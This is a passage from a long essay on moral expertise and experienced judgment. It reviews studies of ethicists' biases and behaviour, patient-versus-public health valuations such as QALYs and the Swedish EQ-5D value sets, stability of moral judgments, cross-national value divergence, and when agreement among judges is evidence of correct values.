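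Horvath and Wiegmann (2021), in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, report more encouraging results from a preregistered comparison of ethicists and lay people on five known biases. In one story, Carl can save five swimmers from a shark by making a noise, but the shark will then kill a fisherman. Participants said whether Carl should make a noise "which will result in" either the five being saved or the fisherman being killed. The wording had a significant effect on lay people but not on ethicists.

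Averaged over all five stories, the biases affected both groups. The effect was smaller for ethicists, but that difference could have been due to chance. According to the paper's conclusion, which the blog Ethical Psychology (2021) reproduces, ethicists were less biased in two stories, the one about the shark and a version of the disease problem. Wiegmann acknowledged in an online discussion that only the difference on the disease problem would remain statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

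Philosophers had shown no advantage on this kind of problem in 2015. The comparison groups may explain the difference, since Horvath and Wiegmann compared ethicists with lay people, while Schwitzgebel and Cushman compared philosophers with other academics. If years of university education make people a little more careful with numbers and studying ethics adds nothing, philosophers would do better than lay people but no better than other academics. To settle this, a study would have to test ethicists, other academics and lay people on the same materials.

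### Changing the viewpoint, the smell or the options

Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013), in *Moral Intuitions*, tested whether people judge a dilemma differently when the person facing it is "you" rather than someone else. Philosophers and non-philosophers both did, by about the same amount but in opposite directions. A follow-up in the same year got the same result, but Horvath and Wiegmann found no such effect in either group, mention another failed replication, and think the effect probably does not exist. This bias should therefore not count against philosophers.

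The follow-up also reported that a clean smell of Lysol on the questionnaire swayed philosophers, but *The (un)reliability of moral judgments* lists that result as not statistically significant. The paper also finds strong signs that researchers in this area publish mostly their successes. It takes order effects much more seriously.

The evidence on irrelevant options is better, though less consistent. Most people think it is wrong to push the man in front of the trolley. The philosopher Peter Unger predicted that they would change their minds if the story included other options, even though these don't change what pushing would do. *When killing the heavy man seems right*, an early test, found no significant effect with Unger's own materials but found one with adapted materials. *Intuitive Expertise and Irrelevant Options*, by Wiegmann, Horvath and Meyer, then included moral philosophers.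 The extra options made pushing seem more acceptable, and the philosophers were no less susceptible than lay people.

In a 2019 study, Guido Löhr found that philosophers answered more consistently than lay people about Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that would give a person any experiences she liked while she floated in a tank. This consistency is an advantage, though consistent answers can still be wrong.

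Philosophers also have some of the skills that Singer listed. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite studies in which philosophers did unusually well on simple maths problems with tempting wrong answers, and in which philosophy graduate students evaluated arguments better than comparison groups, including schoolteachers. Perhaps people with these skills are more likely to choose philosophy. But being good with arguments does not seem to make a person's first reaction to a case more stable.

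### What philosophers believe about their expertise

Niv and Sulitzeanu-Kenan (2022), in *An Empirical Perspective on Moral Expertise*, surveyed 4,087 philosophers from 96 countries. The vast majority believed in moral expertise and thought philosophical training helps people acquire it. According to the excerpt on Ethical Psychology, a fairly small minority thought philosophers have no advantage in moral analysis or moral judgement.

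The survey measured philosophers' opinions of their own judgement, not its quality. In *An empirical study of philosophers' views about "moral expertise"* (2021), on his blog Leiter Reports, Brian Leiter picked out a finding that amused him. Moral philosophers, and philosophers who advise public bodies, tended to rate philosophers' moral judgement more highly than other philosophers did. They may know the work best, but they also have the most to gain if it is well regarded.

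Niv and Sulitzeanu-Kenan (2023) discuss William Smith's suggestion that many philosophers deny moral expertise because they think it conflicts with liberal democracy, in *Liberal-Democratic Values and Philosophers' Beliefs about Moral Expertise*. But a philosopher could reject rule by experts and still accept that some people make better moral judgments than others, just as she can respect economists without wanting them to replace parliament.

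### Slow argument

Defenders of philosophical expertise reply that these experiments test the wrong thing. Ethicists usually work towards reflective equilibrium between cases and principles, and their colleagues then criticise the result, sometimes for years, whereas a verdict on an isolated story after half a minute involves neither step. Egler and Ross (2018), in *Philosophical expertise under the microscope*, think a more precise account of what philosophers are expert in would partly vindicate their reliance on intuitions.

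The complaint that the puzzles are unfamiliar is weak, since trolley problems are among the most familiar in the subject. The complaint about speed is stronger. Ninety-eight seconds is longer than 49 but far less than the time a philosopher spends on an article, and the experiments cannot show what happens over months. A philosopher can also go back to a case, and after seeing Push and Switch many times in both orders, she may notice that her opinion of Switch keeps changing and stop relying on it.

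But if she doesn't notice the mistake, her slow argument may build on it. Suppose her theory depends on three verdicts, and each has an 80% chance of staying the same when somebody reorders or rewords the cases. If the three are independent, the chance that all stay the same is about 51%. Her colleagues will catch some unstable verdicts, but not the ones they all learned from the same textbook.

Practice also improves judgement more when people find out how they did. Schwitzgebel and Cushman suggest that training with feedback might reduce bias where warnings and reflection failed, and they cite work on forecasters. Forecasters eventually learn whether their predictions came true, whereas ethicists learn only whether they persuaded their colleagues.

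### Disagreement about theories

If slow argument reliably led philosophers to the truth, those who had argued for decades should mostly agree. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, David Bourget and David Chalmers asked professional philosophers which of three approaches to ethics they accepted or leaned towards. Respondents could choose more than one:

- 37% chose virtue ethics, which starts from what a person of good character would do;
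- 32% chose deontology, which holds that some acts are wrong even when they have the best results;
- 31% chose consequentialism, which judges acts by their results.

At least 63% of the respondents did not endorse the correct approach, whichever one that is. These figures cover philosophers in every field, so they only roughly indicate how far specialists in ethics disagree. Mintz-Woo cites the PhilPapers surveys as evidence of widespread disagreement in moral philosophy, and ethicists continue to defend all three approaches in print. Philosophers also disagree about individual principles such as double effect, which about 60% endorsed in the 2015 experiment.

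Philosophers agree more about some cases than about theories. In the same PhilPapers survey, 63% would divert the trolley in the Switch case and 13% would not. People can reach the same verdict for different reasons, so a hospital committee might often agree on what to do without agreeing on why. But the experiments suggest that the verdict on Switch is also one of the easiest to shift.

This disagreement is strong evidence against the idea that most moral philosophers are what Mintz-Woo calls strong moral experts. A strong expert knows the correct moral position and reliably draws the right conclusions from it. A weak expert knows the positions that may be correct and can work out what follows from each, but does not know which to accept. Mintz-Woo argues that moral philosophers are well placed to be weak experts, and should help other people see a theory's drawbacks before accepting it.

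The experiments do little to weaken this modest claim, because working out what a principle implies is much closer to the skills on which philosophers have done well. For example, the professor could tell the committee that if a spinal injury lowers a patient's priority because it makes life harder, severe arthritis should too. The members may then reject the rule or accept the consequence. Either way, she has helped them, even if her own reaction to the rule is no steadier than theirs.

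### Do ethicists behave better?

Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust (2014), in *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, surveyed 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other subjects. They asked about eight behaviors, including voting, giving to charity, answering students' emails and keeping in touch with one's mother, and could check some answers against records or direct tests. Ethicists did not behave clearly better than both other groups on any of the eight.

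The results on meat are the most striking. Of the ethicists, 60% said that regularly eating mammals was morally bad, compared with 45% of the other philosophers and 19% of the other professors. Yet 37% of the ethicists said they had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, compared with 33% of the other philosophers and 45% of the other professors. These totals don't prove that any ethicist acted against her own view, since the 37% could all belong to the 40% who didn't call it bad. But the ethicists disapproved about three times as often as the other professors, so we would expect them to eat much less meat, and the difference was small.

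Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner (2019) repeated the study with 417 professors in German-speaking countries. Ethicists again behaved no better than other professors on the great majority of issues. The exception was vegetarianism, where ethicists held stricter views about meat and reported eating less of it. On some other issues, philosophers were more lenient than other professors, so the stricter views American ethicists expressed on some issues may not generalize.

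Whether this reflects on ethicists' judgement depends on why people fail to do what they think is right. They may lack willpower, like a doctor who smokes despite knowing exactly how dangerous it is. In that case, if eating meat is wrong, the American ethicists judged better than their colleagues but failed to act on their judgement. However, some philosophers hold that a sincere moral judgement brings at least some motivation. On that view, an ethicist who condemns meat and happily orders steak every night may not really believe what she says, in which case a survey of her opinions would not reveal her judgement.

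Conduct can also corrupt judgement, because people who enjoy something have a motive to find the arguments for it convincing. The meat figures suggest that this motive is not overwhelming. More than a third of the American ethicists had just eaten mammal meat, yet the American ethicists as a whole condemned eating it more often than any other group in the study.

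## How value estimates change with experience

Experience can shift people's value estimates up or down, bring different people's estimates closer together, and make the estimates more accurate. These effects are easy to confuse, but a study may find any one of them without the others.

Suppose five people who can walk value life with paraplegia at 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, on a scale where 0 is as bad as being dead and 1 is full health. All five later develop paraplegia. If their estimates rise to 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, the average has risen from 0.5 to 0.7, but they disagree as much as before. If their estimates instead change to 0.45, 0.475, 0.5, 0.525 and 0.55, they nearly agree, but the average is still 0.5.

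Whether the judges have become more accurate depends on the true value. If it is 0.8, the rise in their estimates cuts their average error from 0.3 to 0.14, while the narrowing of their spread leaves it at 0.3. If it is 0.5, the rise increases their average error from 0.12 to 0.2, while the narrowing reduces it to 0.03. Researchers can measure the shift and the spread from the judges' answers, but they need the true value to calculate the error.

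### Trading years of life for health

Health economists put numbers on the value of different states of health, which makes it easy to see how these values change and how much they differ between people. In one common method, the time trade-off, an interviewer asks the builder to imagine living ten more years in his present health, and then asks how many years in full health would be just as good. If he would give up two of the ten years to regain full health, he values his present state at 8/10, or 0.8. If he would give up five, he values it at 0.5. Some versions allow negative values for states a person considers worse than being dead.

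Economists multiply these values by time to get quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. Ten years at 0.8 count as eight QALYs. Health agencies use QALYs to compare treatments for different diseases, so a change in the values can change which treatments a country pays for.

In another method, the standard gamble, people say what risk of immediate death they would accept for a chance of perfect health. Someone who would accept a risk of up to 20% values her health at 0.8. Researchers also use a visual analogue scale, on which people mark how good their health is between the worst and the best they can imagine.

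All of these numbers need careful reading. The builder might refuse to give up any time because he wants to see his daughter grow up. He would then score 1, even if he finds life in a wheelchair much harder than walking. *Do we agree on health state outcomes?* (2026), a review comparing the time trade-off with other measures, found that differences were small on average but agreement varied from study to study.

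### Patients and the public

In *Mind the gap*, Peeters (2011) reports a meta-analysis of 30 studies comparing patients' valuations with those of other people, first published with Anne Stiggelbout in 2010. Patients' values were on average 0.05 higher on the time trade-off and 0.04 higher on the visual analogue scale, with no clear difference on the standard gamble.

The gap depended heavily on what the patients were valuing. In three time trade-off comparisons, patients valued their own health while other people valued a description, and the patients' values were 0.24 higher. In the other 22, both groups valued a description, and the difference was only 0.02. In a trade-off over ten years, 0.24 is almost two and a half years and 0.02 is about ten weeks. But three comparisons are not many, and the contrast was no longer significant after Peeters and Stiggelbout corrected for the number of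 tests they had run.

An earlier meta-analysis had reached a different overall result. *Comparison of General Population, Patient, and Carer Utility Values* reports that it found patients and the public gave almost identical values to hypothetical states, and that patients' values were lower on the time trade-off. Peeters and Stiggelbout object that earlier work treated several valuations from the same people as independent. *The EORTC QLU-C10D discrete choice experiment for cancer patients* still describes the question as unsettled. But both meta-analyses found higher values when patients judged their own health, which is the builder's situation.

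Even the direction of the gap varies between diseases. In *Differences in health state valuation for small, low-risk thyroid cancer*, survivors gave higher values than the public. The same paper cites a study in which patients with breast or colorectal cancer gave lower values than the public. *Comparison of health state values derived from patients and individuals* (Gandhi, Tan and colleagues, 2017) also found that patients in Singapore gave lower values.

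These findings are all about shifts, but to learn whether experience makes people agree, we need to know how far individual answers lie from the average. *Patient and general population values for luminal and perianal fistulising Crohn’s disease* reports this for about 200 patients and 221 members of the public, who valued the same four descriptions of Crohn's disease, a chronic inflammation of the gut. The standard deviation, in brackets, measures the spread.

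| Description | Patients' average | Public's average |
|---|---|---|
| Mild bowel disease | 0.87 (0.26) | 0.88 (0.25) |
| Mild bowel disease with fistulas near the anus | 0.80 (0.29) | 0.80 (0.26) |
| Severe bowel disease | 0.73 (0.31) | 0.65 (0.29) |
| Severe bowel disease with fistulas near the anus | 0.69 (0.33) | 0.59 (0.31) |

The patients valued the severe states more highly than the public did, but their answers were slightly more spread out on all four descriptions. About 30% of the patients would not have given up any time to escape severe bowel disease, compared with 10% of the public. Yet a quarter of the patients valued the same state at 0.5 or less. In this study, experience is associated with a shift in values but not with convergence. The study compared two groups at one time, so it cannot show how any patient's answers changed after she fell ill.

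### Sweden's two sets of values

Many health agencies avoid new interviews by using a questionnaire called the EQ-5D. People report whether they have problems with mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. A table called a value set then gives a number for every combination of answers. Researchers usually build the table by asking members of the public to imagine living with different combinations of problems, but Sweden's reimbursement agency prefers values from people who are in the health state being valued.

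Burström, Sun and colleagues (2013), in *Swedish experience-based value sets for EQ-5D health states*, built a table of values for health states from two postal surveys. About 45,000 people filled in the EQ-5D and marked, on a line from 0 to 10, how many years in full health would be worth ten years in their current health. The researchers worked out how much each kind of problem lowered the answers. A person who reports no problems scores 0.97. Severe anxiety or depression lowers the score by 0.208, severe pain lowers it by 0.090, and having at least one severe problem lowers it by another 0.043. Severe anxiety or depression alone therefore gives a score of about 0.72, and severe pain alone gives about 0.84.

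In the survey, people's answers to the EQ-5D explained only about 24% of the variation in how they valued their health, so people who gave the same answers often valued their health very differently. Some of them probably had illnesses that the EQ-5D does not cover, and others may have misunderstood the question. People in identical health could therefore disagree much less than these results suggest, but the survey provides no evidence that they nearly agree.

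Sun, Chuang and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating a social value set for EQ-5D-5L in Sweden*, later produced a table of values from interviews with 775 members of the public, who valued health states they imagined being in. They used a newer version of the questionnaire with five levels of severity, for which Sweden already had a table based on people's experience of their own health. The worst possible state had an imagined value of −0.31, which is worse than being dead, and an experience-based value of 0.24. For mild states, the experience-based values were lower than the imagined ones. Pain mattered most to people imagining a state, while anxiety or depression mattered most to people valuing their own.

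Across the possible health states, the standard deviation is 0.26 for imagined values and 0.14 for experience-based values. These figures appear to describe how much the values differ between health states, not how much people disagree about the same state. If so, the lower figure doesn't show that judgments converge with experience. Experienced judges could give good and bad health similar values and still disagree with one another about each state.

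The choice of table changes the estimated value of treatment. Curing someone in the worst state for a year is worth 1.31 QALYs on the imagined values but only 0.73 on the experience-based ones. Keeping that person alive for a year without a cure is worth 0.24 on the experience-based values and has a negative value on the imagined ones. Experience-based values for severe disability therefore strengthen the case for saving disabled people's lives and weaken the case for curing disability. The builder would probably welcome the stronger case for intensive care but worry about the weaker case for research into spinal repair.

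Sun and colleagues warn that experience may not explain the whole difference between the two tables, because they come from completely different methods. For example, the scale in the 2013 survey stopped at zero, so nobody could rate their own health as worse than being dead.

Agencies elsewhere, including the one for England and Wales, use the public's values. Supporters of this policy argue that taxpayers fund health care, so their preferences should count. That may be a good reason to give the public a say, but it does not make the public's estimates more accurate. *Whom should we ask?*, a review of the debate, found 82 articles with arguments for one side or the other.

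### Why patients and the public differ

Researchers most readily cite adaptation as the explanation. The builder learned to drive with hand controls, took up different hobbies and stopped judging his days by what he used to do. Healthy people tend not to allow for this when they imagine being paralysed. Philosophers dispute whether adaptation is insight or error, but either way it would raise the value patients place on their own lives.

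When healthy people imagine being paralysed, they may also focus too much on the wheelchair, although most of a paralysed person's day consists of ordinary things such as meals, work and television. Burström and colleagues think that general health surveys reduce this problem, because people value their health as a whole before anyone directs their attention to a particular disease. The same tendency may help explain why people who only imagine a health state give so much weight to pain, which is easy to picture, and less to anxiety.

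A third possibility is that patients use the scale differently. Before his accident, the builder might have rated his health 80 out of 100, taking 100 to mean the fitness of a professional athlete. Five years later he might say 80 again, but take 100 to mean the best health he thinks a paralysed man could have. His ratings would be the same even though he believes his health is worse. The time trade-off is less prone to this problem because a year is the same length for everyone, but he still has to imagine full health to answer it. Krabbe, Tromp and colleagues (2011), in *Are patients' judgments of health status really different from the general population?*, suspected that measurement methods account for most of the gap between patients' judgments and the public's.

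The standard gamble can hide a difference in values. Peeters and Stiggelbout think they found no gap with this method because people dislike risking death. If nearly everyone refuses a gamble that might kill them, nearly everyone's values will be close to the top of the scale, whatever they think of the illness. The closer agreement would reflect only a shared fear of the gamble.

Finally, the patients studied may be unusual. *Utility Values for Advanced Soft Tissue Sarcoma Health States* compares the public's value for a worsening cancer, 0.30, with patients' value of 0.56. But the patients came from a trial that recruited only people who had responded well to chemotherapy, and they answered a different kind of question than the public did. In Singapore, most of the differences that Gandhi and colleagues found were no longer statistically significant after they adjusted for who had taken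 part.

Selection can make value estimates shift and converge without anyone changing their mind. Suppose 100 people have a spinal injury, and 60 value their lives at 0.8 while 40 value theirs at 0.3. The average is 0.6 and the standard deviation is about 0.24. If half of the unhappier group are too ill or too miserable to answer, the average rises to about 0.68 and the standard deviation falls to about 0.22. The Swedish postal survey probably had this problem in a mild form. Only 50 of its 49,169 respondents reported severe problems with mobility, and the people worst affected are presumably the least likely to return a form.

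Following the same people over time removes part of the difficulty. *An experience- and preference-based EQ-5D-3L value set*, for example, uses 18 months of data from patients who had broken a bone. If a patient's value rises between interviews, the rise can't be the result of recruiting happier patients. But patients may still drop out, and researchers can seldom interview them before an unexpected accident.

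If patients gave higher values mainly because they understood illness better, they should also have given higher values to written descriptions of it, but in Peeters and Stiggelbout's meta-analysis they hardly did. Adaptation to their own condition would fit this pattern better, and so would selection or a reluctance to trade away their own lives. A defender of experienced judges can reply that many of the descriptions covered states the patients had never been in. To test whether that explains the result, researchers would have to ask people to value a description that closely matched their own condition and then the condition itself.

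### From a panel of professionals to population surveys

The Global Burden of Disease study, which estimates how much health the world loses to each illness and injury, changed the kind of judge it used. Its disability weights run in the opposite direction to the values above, with 0 for full health and 1 for a loss equivalent to death. A panel of health professionals set the weights by deliberation for the first version, published in 1996. Other teams then produced their own weights. Haagsma, Polinder and colleagues (2014), in *Review of disability weight studies*, point out that these weights differed in their panels, descriptions and methods, which makes it hard to tell how much the choice of judges mattered.

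For the 2010 version, the researchers surveyed 14,710 members of the public in Bangladesh, Indonesia, Peru, Tanzania and the United States, and another 16,328 through a website, according to *Burden of Depressive Disorders by Country, Sex, Age, and Year*. Participants read plain-language descriptions of two health states, drawn at random from 220, and said which was healthier.

A statistical model turns these choices into distances. If half the participants think a person with condition A is healthier than one with condition B, the model treats the two conditions as equally severe. If 84% choose A, it places them one standard deviation apart, and larger majorities mean a greater distance. The method needs some disagreement, because if everyone gave the same answer to every comparison, the researchers would know the order of the conditions but not the distances between them.

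To fix the ends of the scale, the researchers asked some participants to compare health programmes. If a participant thinks preventing 2,000 cases of a lifelong condition does as much good as preventing 1,000 deaths, each case counts as half a death, so the condition's weight is 0.5.

*Assessing disability weights based on the responses of 30,660 people* repeated the exercise in Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands and Sweden. It notes that the 2010 results suggested broadly similar judgements across countries, and that researchers have argued about how much this means. *How do Japanese rate the severity of different diseases and injuries?*, a survey of 37,318 people, found that the Japanese weights correlated highly with the global ones, but that 55 of the 226 comparable weights differed by more than a factor of two.

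Both results can be true, because a correlation mostly reflects whether two lists rise and fall together. If every Japanese weight were exactly 40% of the global weight, the correlation would be perfect even though no pair of weights matched. However, a factor of two matters little for trivial conditions such as mild anaemia, which had a Japanese weight of 0.004, with an uncertainty range from 0.001 to 0.009.

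Neethling, Jelsma and colleagues (2016), in *Disability weights from a household survey in a low socio-economic setting*, questioned whether one universal set of weights represents the preferences of poor communities, and derived separate weights for Lavender Hill in Cape Town. The worry is reasonable, since a leg injury harms a labourer more than an accountant. National averages could also agree closely even if people within each country disagreed a great deal.

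We learn little about experience from the move from professionals to the public, because most people in both groups were imagining the conditions. The change may not even have brought the weights closer to patients' views. On the visual analogue scale, Peeters and Stiggelbout found that the public's values were lower than patients', while those of professionals and proxies (people who answer on a patient's behalf) were not clearly different from patients'. That result rests on six comparisons and fits poorly with the physicians' expectation that patients with spinal injuries would be much unhappier than they were.

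The judges changed, and so did the question. Asking who is healthier leaves out much of what the builder knows. He would agree at once that a man who can walk is healthier than he is, but he could still deny that the other man has a better life.

### Judging the same dilemma three times

Crediting experience with a change in someone's moral views requires knowing how much those views change anyway. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, gave 288 people six dilemmas in which a character could sacrifice one person to save five. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether the character should do it. About a week later, they rated the same dilemmas with the characters' names changed.

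Nearly half of the ratings (49%) were different the second time, by about two points on average. In 14% of cases, the person switched from favouring an act to opposing it, or the reverse. Just over half of the participants did this on at least one dilemma. At least one of the two verdicts in each reversal must have been wrong, so at least 7% of all the verdicts were wrong.

The researchers then tested whether people had changed their minds for good reasons. In a third round, participants who had changed a rating once were more likely to change it again, whereas someone who had found a convincing argument would be expected to keep the new rating. Only 16% of participants said they had changed their minds after thinking about a dilemma or discussing it, and they accounted for less than a fifth of the changes. People with high scores for actively open-minded thinking changed their ratings about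 as often as everyone else.

Some of this change may come from careless answers. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong accept that measurement error could explain part of it, and that people may take real decisions more seriously than questionnaires. Still, the overall correlation between the first two rounds was 0.66, close to those other researchers have found for questionnaires about moral principles, so answers to the dilemmas do not seem unusually unstable.

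Ratings were a little steadier between the second and third rounds, when 43% changed and 12% crossed the midpoint. Repetition may have helped people settle on an answer. But 47 participants had dropped out of the analysis by then, some because they failed an attention check, and those who remained may have been more careful.

The results give a baseline for studies of experience. Suppose a researcher asks 100 people about one dilemma before and after a year abroad, and 14 of them reverse their verdicts. The same number could have reversed after a week at home, so she needs a comparison group who stayed behind. The average verdict may also stay the same despite these reversals, if seven people switch in each direction.

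### Travel and chosen changes of life

Travel seems to be a good way to gain moral experience, since travellers see that people can live decently under very different rules. In 2017, Jackson Lu and colleagues published research on foreign experience and moral relativism, the view that right and wrong depend on culture or circumstances. They were interested in the breadth of a person's foreign experience, or how many countries she has been to, which differs from its depth, or how long she has lived in one of them. In Hume's terms, a tourist who has passed through twenty countries has plenty of comparison but little practice.

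If someone comes home from abroad a relativist, her views have changed, but they may not be closer to other people's. She may now disagree with her family about whether foreign customs are wrong. The change also doesn't show that her views are more accurate. She may have learned that a practice she condemned does no harm, or she may have grown used to seeing people break rules that were worth keeping.

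She may also have been a relativist before she left. People choose most of the large changes in their lives, and they tend to choose ones that suit them. If nurses care more about helping others than bankers do, nursing may have made them more caring, or they may have chosen it because they already were. A survey of nurses and bankers in mid-career cannot separate these explanations. In 2014, Anat Bardi and colleagues therefore looked at people's values before and after life changes they had chosen. If the nurses already differed from the bankers on their first day of training, experience of nursing cannot have caused that initial difference.

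Mill's test can give a biased result when people choose their experiences. Many people who have tried both city and country life left one because they disliked it. A majority of those who have tried both may prefer the country simply because contented city-dwellers never moved. The builder who became paraplegic is a better witness in this respect, because the fall from the roof was an accident.

### Values across countries

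Between 1981 and 2022, differences between countries grew on 27 of 40 questions about values in the World Values Survey, according to *Worldwide divergence of values* (Jackson and Medvedev, 2024). The study used answers from 406,185 people in 76 countries to questions such as whether divorce is justifiable and whether children should learn obedience. The spread of opinion about homosexuality increased most, by 141%. Some social scientists had expected trade, travel and mass media to bring the world's values together.

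Two societies' values can move in the same direction while the gap between them widens. Between 2000 and about 2020, acceptance of homosexuality, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, so the gap grew from 0.20 to 0.30. On another question, the two societies converged. In 2000, 53% of people in Canada and 19% in Hong Kong named responsibility as an important quality in a child. Two decades later, the figures were 47% and 52%.

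The divergence was mostly between rich Western countries and the rest of the world, and it has slowed. In 33 countries with data for three decades, values were more distinctive in the 2000s than in the 1990s, with no clear further increase in the 2010s. The values of neighbouring countries have grown more alike. Jackson and Medvedev found that disagreement among citizens rose in some countries and fell in others, with no general trend.

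This is good evidence that contact between cultures is not enough to make values converge, at least on the questions the survey covered. It is much weaker evidence about experienced judges. The survey samples different people each time, so a country's average can change because young people replace old ones, even if nobody has changed their mind. And a defender of Mill would predict agreement only among people who had lived through the same things. Few Canadians and Pakistanis have done that, even though they have watched many of the same films since 1981.

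### Looking at bad paintings

The effects of experience are easier to study in art, because researchers can supply the experience themselves. Psychologists have long known that people often come to like something more just because they have seen it repeatedly. This mere exposure effect raises a difficulty for Hume's appeal to practised critics. If they admire the great painters only because they have seen so many reproductions, their agreement is little evidence that the paintings are good.

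In 2013, Aaron Meskin and colleagues found that repeated exposure to bad paintings lowered people's liking for them. Familiarity therefore does not raise liking for everything, and its effect may depend on what people are looking at. This fits what Hume said about showy work.

The viewers might have been bored, so the result does not by itself show that their taste had improved. Boredom should lower liking for good paintings too, so a researcher can check for it by showing good ones equally often. She can also ask viewers what they now notice. A viewer who points to clumsy light in a picture she once enjoyed, rather than only saying she is sick of it, has probably learned to see more. But the researcher has to decide in advance which paintings are good, and someone who admires the ones she calls bad could accept all her data and conclude that repeated viewing had spoiled people's taste.

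## When agreement among judges is evidence of correct values

Suppose twenty people disagree widely about how good life with paraplegia is. Some think it is hardly worth living, and others think it is nearly as good as life with working legs. All twenty then become paraplegic, and ten years later nearly all of them value it at about 0.8. Their agreement suggests that they may have found out how good it is, since it would otherwise be strange for people who started so far apart to end up in the same place.

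A detective reasons in the same way when three witnesses describe the same car. She concludes that the car existed, because that explains their agreement better than luck does. She would be much less confident if she learned that the witnesses could have compared accounts before speaking to her.

### Smith's argument and Williams's doubt

Michael Smith applied this reasoning to morality as a whole in *The Moral Problem* (1994), in answer to philosophers who think that lasting moral disagreement counts against realism. In *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence*, Hassan quotes Smith's three replies. The first is that people already agree about a great deal. The second is that disputes that once looked permanent, such as those over women's rights, have ended partly through moral argument. The third is that where a present dispute looks hopeless, we can often explain why without supposing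 that fully rational people would still be divided. Smith concluded that fully rational people would come to desire the same things. He thought moral argument tends to produce agreement because people are converging on moral truths that are far from obvious but that reason can discover.

According to Lillehammer's *Moral Error Theory* (2004), Smith analyses moral reasons in terms of the desires that fully rational people would share. On this analysis, if their desires would not converge, there are no moral reasons.

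Bernard Williams had already questioned the comparison with science in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). He accepted that people might one day agree about ethics. When scientists agree, the best explanation may be that their answer describes the world correctly. In ethics, he thought, it would be a mistake to say that "convergence has been guided by how things actually are". For example, nearly everyone thinks that parents should feed their children. People who did not care whether their children ate would have left few descendants, and that explains the agreement without assuming that everyone has noticed the same moral fact.

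Hassan points out that Williams states this contrast in the passage without arguing for it. Someone defending it would have to show that other causes could produce moral agreement, and that those causes do not explain agreement in science.

### How strong the evidence is

An investigator can estimate roughly how much agreement among a panel of judges should raise her confidence that they track value, meaning that they judge as they do because of what is really valuable. Suppose she starts out thinking it equally likely that her panel does or doesn't. Of 100 panels like it, she would expect 50 to track value. If each of those has an 80% chance of agreeing after ten years, about 40 will agree. Shared human psychology might also lead members of the other 50 panels to the same answer, and if it does so 60% of the time, another 30 panels will agree. Of the 70 panels that agree, 40 track value,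 so agreement raises the probability that her panel tracks value from 50% to only about 57%.

If shared psychology would produce agreement just 10% of the time, only five of the other 50 panels agree. Then 40 of the 45 panels that agree track value, and the probability rises to 89%. The judges are equally good in both calculations, so the investigator needs to know how often people would agree even if there were nothing to discover.

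The different starting points matter because agreement is more impressive when it goes against what the judges wanted or expected. If all twenty people had hoped from the start that life with paraplegia would be good, their later agreement would need little explanation. It would also be less surprising if they had all spent a year with the same cheerful counsellor.

### A hundred judges who count as five

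A large panel may provide little more evidence than a small one if its members tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose that each judge's estimate of the value of life with paraplegia has a typical error (a standard deviation) of 0.2, and that the errors of any two judges have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the average of n estimates is then:

0.04 × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

When errors are independent, ρ is zero and the variance is 0.04/n. So n judges with correlated errors give the same variance as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges. The table shows this number of independent judges for panels of different sizes.

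| Judges | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 6.9 | 3.6 |
| 100 | 100 | 16.8 | 4.8 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 19.6 | 5.0 |

If the errors of any two judges have a correlation of 0.2, a hundred judges give us about as much information as five independent ones. Another 900 would add almost nothing, so ten independent judges would tell us more than all thousand.

An investigator can't detect the problem from the judges' answers. Suppose the correlation comes from an error that all hundred judges share, such as exaggerating how much walking matters. The error moves every estimate by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the spread between them, which is about 0.18. An investigator who assumed the judges' errors were independent would expect the average to be off by about 0.02, but its typical error is about 0.09, five times as large.

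Without an answer key, she cannot measure how strongly the judges' moral errors are correlated. But she can try to reduce the correlation by choosing judges with different upbringings, teachers and interests, and by keeping them apart until they have answered. If they spend the ten years talking to one another, their estimates may converge because they pick up each other's mistakes.

### Agreement that comes from selection

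Considered judgements agree partly by construction, because Rawls's stability condition removes those that other competent judges do not share.

Imagine that five judges decide 320 yes-or-no cases by tossing coins. All five will give the same answer in about one case in sixteen, or 20 cases. An investigator who keeps only those cases will find perfect agreement, even though the judges were guessing. If each judge were independently right 80% of the time, the panel would be unanimous in about 105 cases. The investigator can therefore learn much more from the number of cases she discarded than from the agreement in those she kept.

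Rawls's condition is still reasonable, because if the judges are reliable and independent, it makes sense to test principles against their unanimous verdicts. But nobody can then cite the agreement among considered judgements as evidence that the judges were reliable. A hospital would make that error if it reappointed only committee members who usually voted with the majority, then cited the committee's frequent unanimity as evidence that its members were reliable.

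### Convergence without reasons

Hassan lists ways in which people come to agree without good reasons. Some of them affect moral argument itself, which Smith relied on. People can be persuaded by a bad argument because the speaker is eloquent or good-looking. In one study that Hassan cites, young Chinese men were more likely to accept an unfair offer if it came from an attractive woman. People also dislike standing out. In a 1936 experiment by Muzafer Sherif, people in a dark room watched a spot of light that only seemed to move. Their reports of the movement differed widely at first but converged when they had to give them in front of a group. Hassan suspects that they were afraid to dissent. They may instead have taken one another's reports as evidence, which would be reasonable when one is unsure, but they still converged on a movement that did not exist.

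Some people are also badly placed to defend their values. When a colonial government runs the schools and the courts, the people it rules may lose the vocabulary they would have used to argue for their own norms, and their silence can then look like agreement reached through debate.

People can also come to agree without argument. More and more people wear the same brands of trainers, but nobody takes this as evidence that those brands are the correct ones. People may also want agreement for its own sake, as football teammates need to wear the same colour but do not much care which. Rulers can also reward agreement. From the seventh century, non-Muslims in Islamic states had to pay a special tax, which gave them a reason to convert, and later generations could take up the new norms sincerely. Danish leaders in the tenth century had political reasons to become Christian, because the Germans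 were threatening them.

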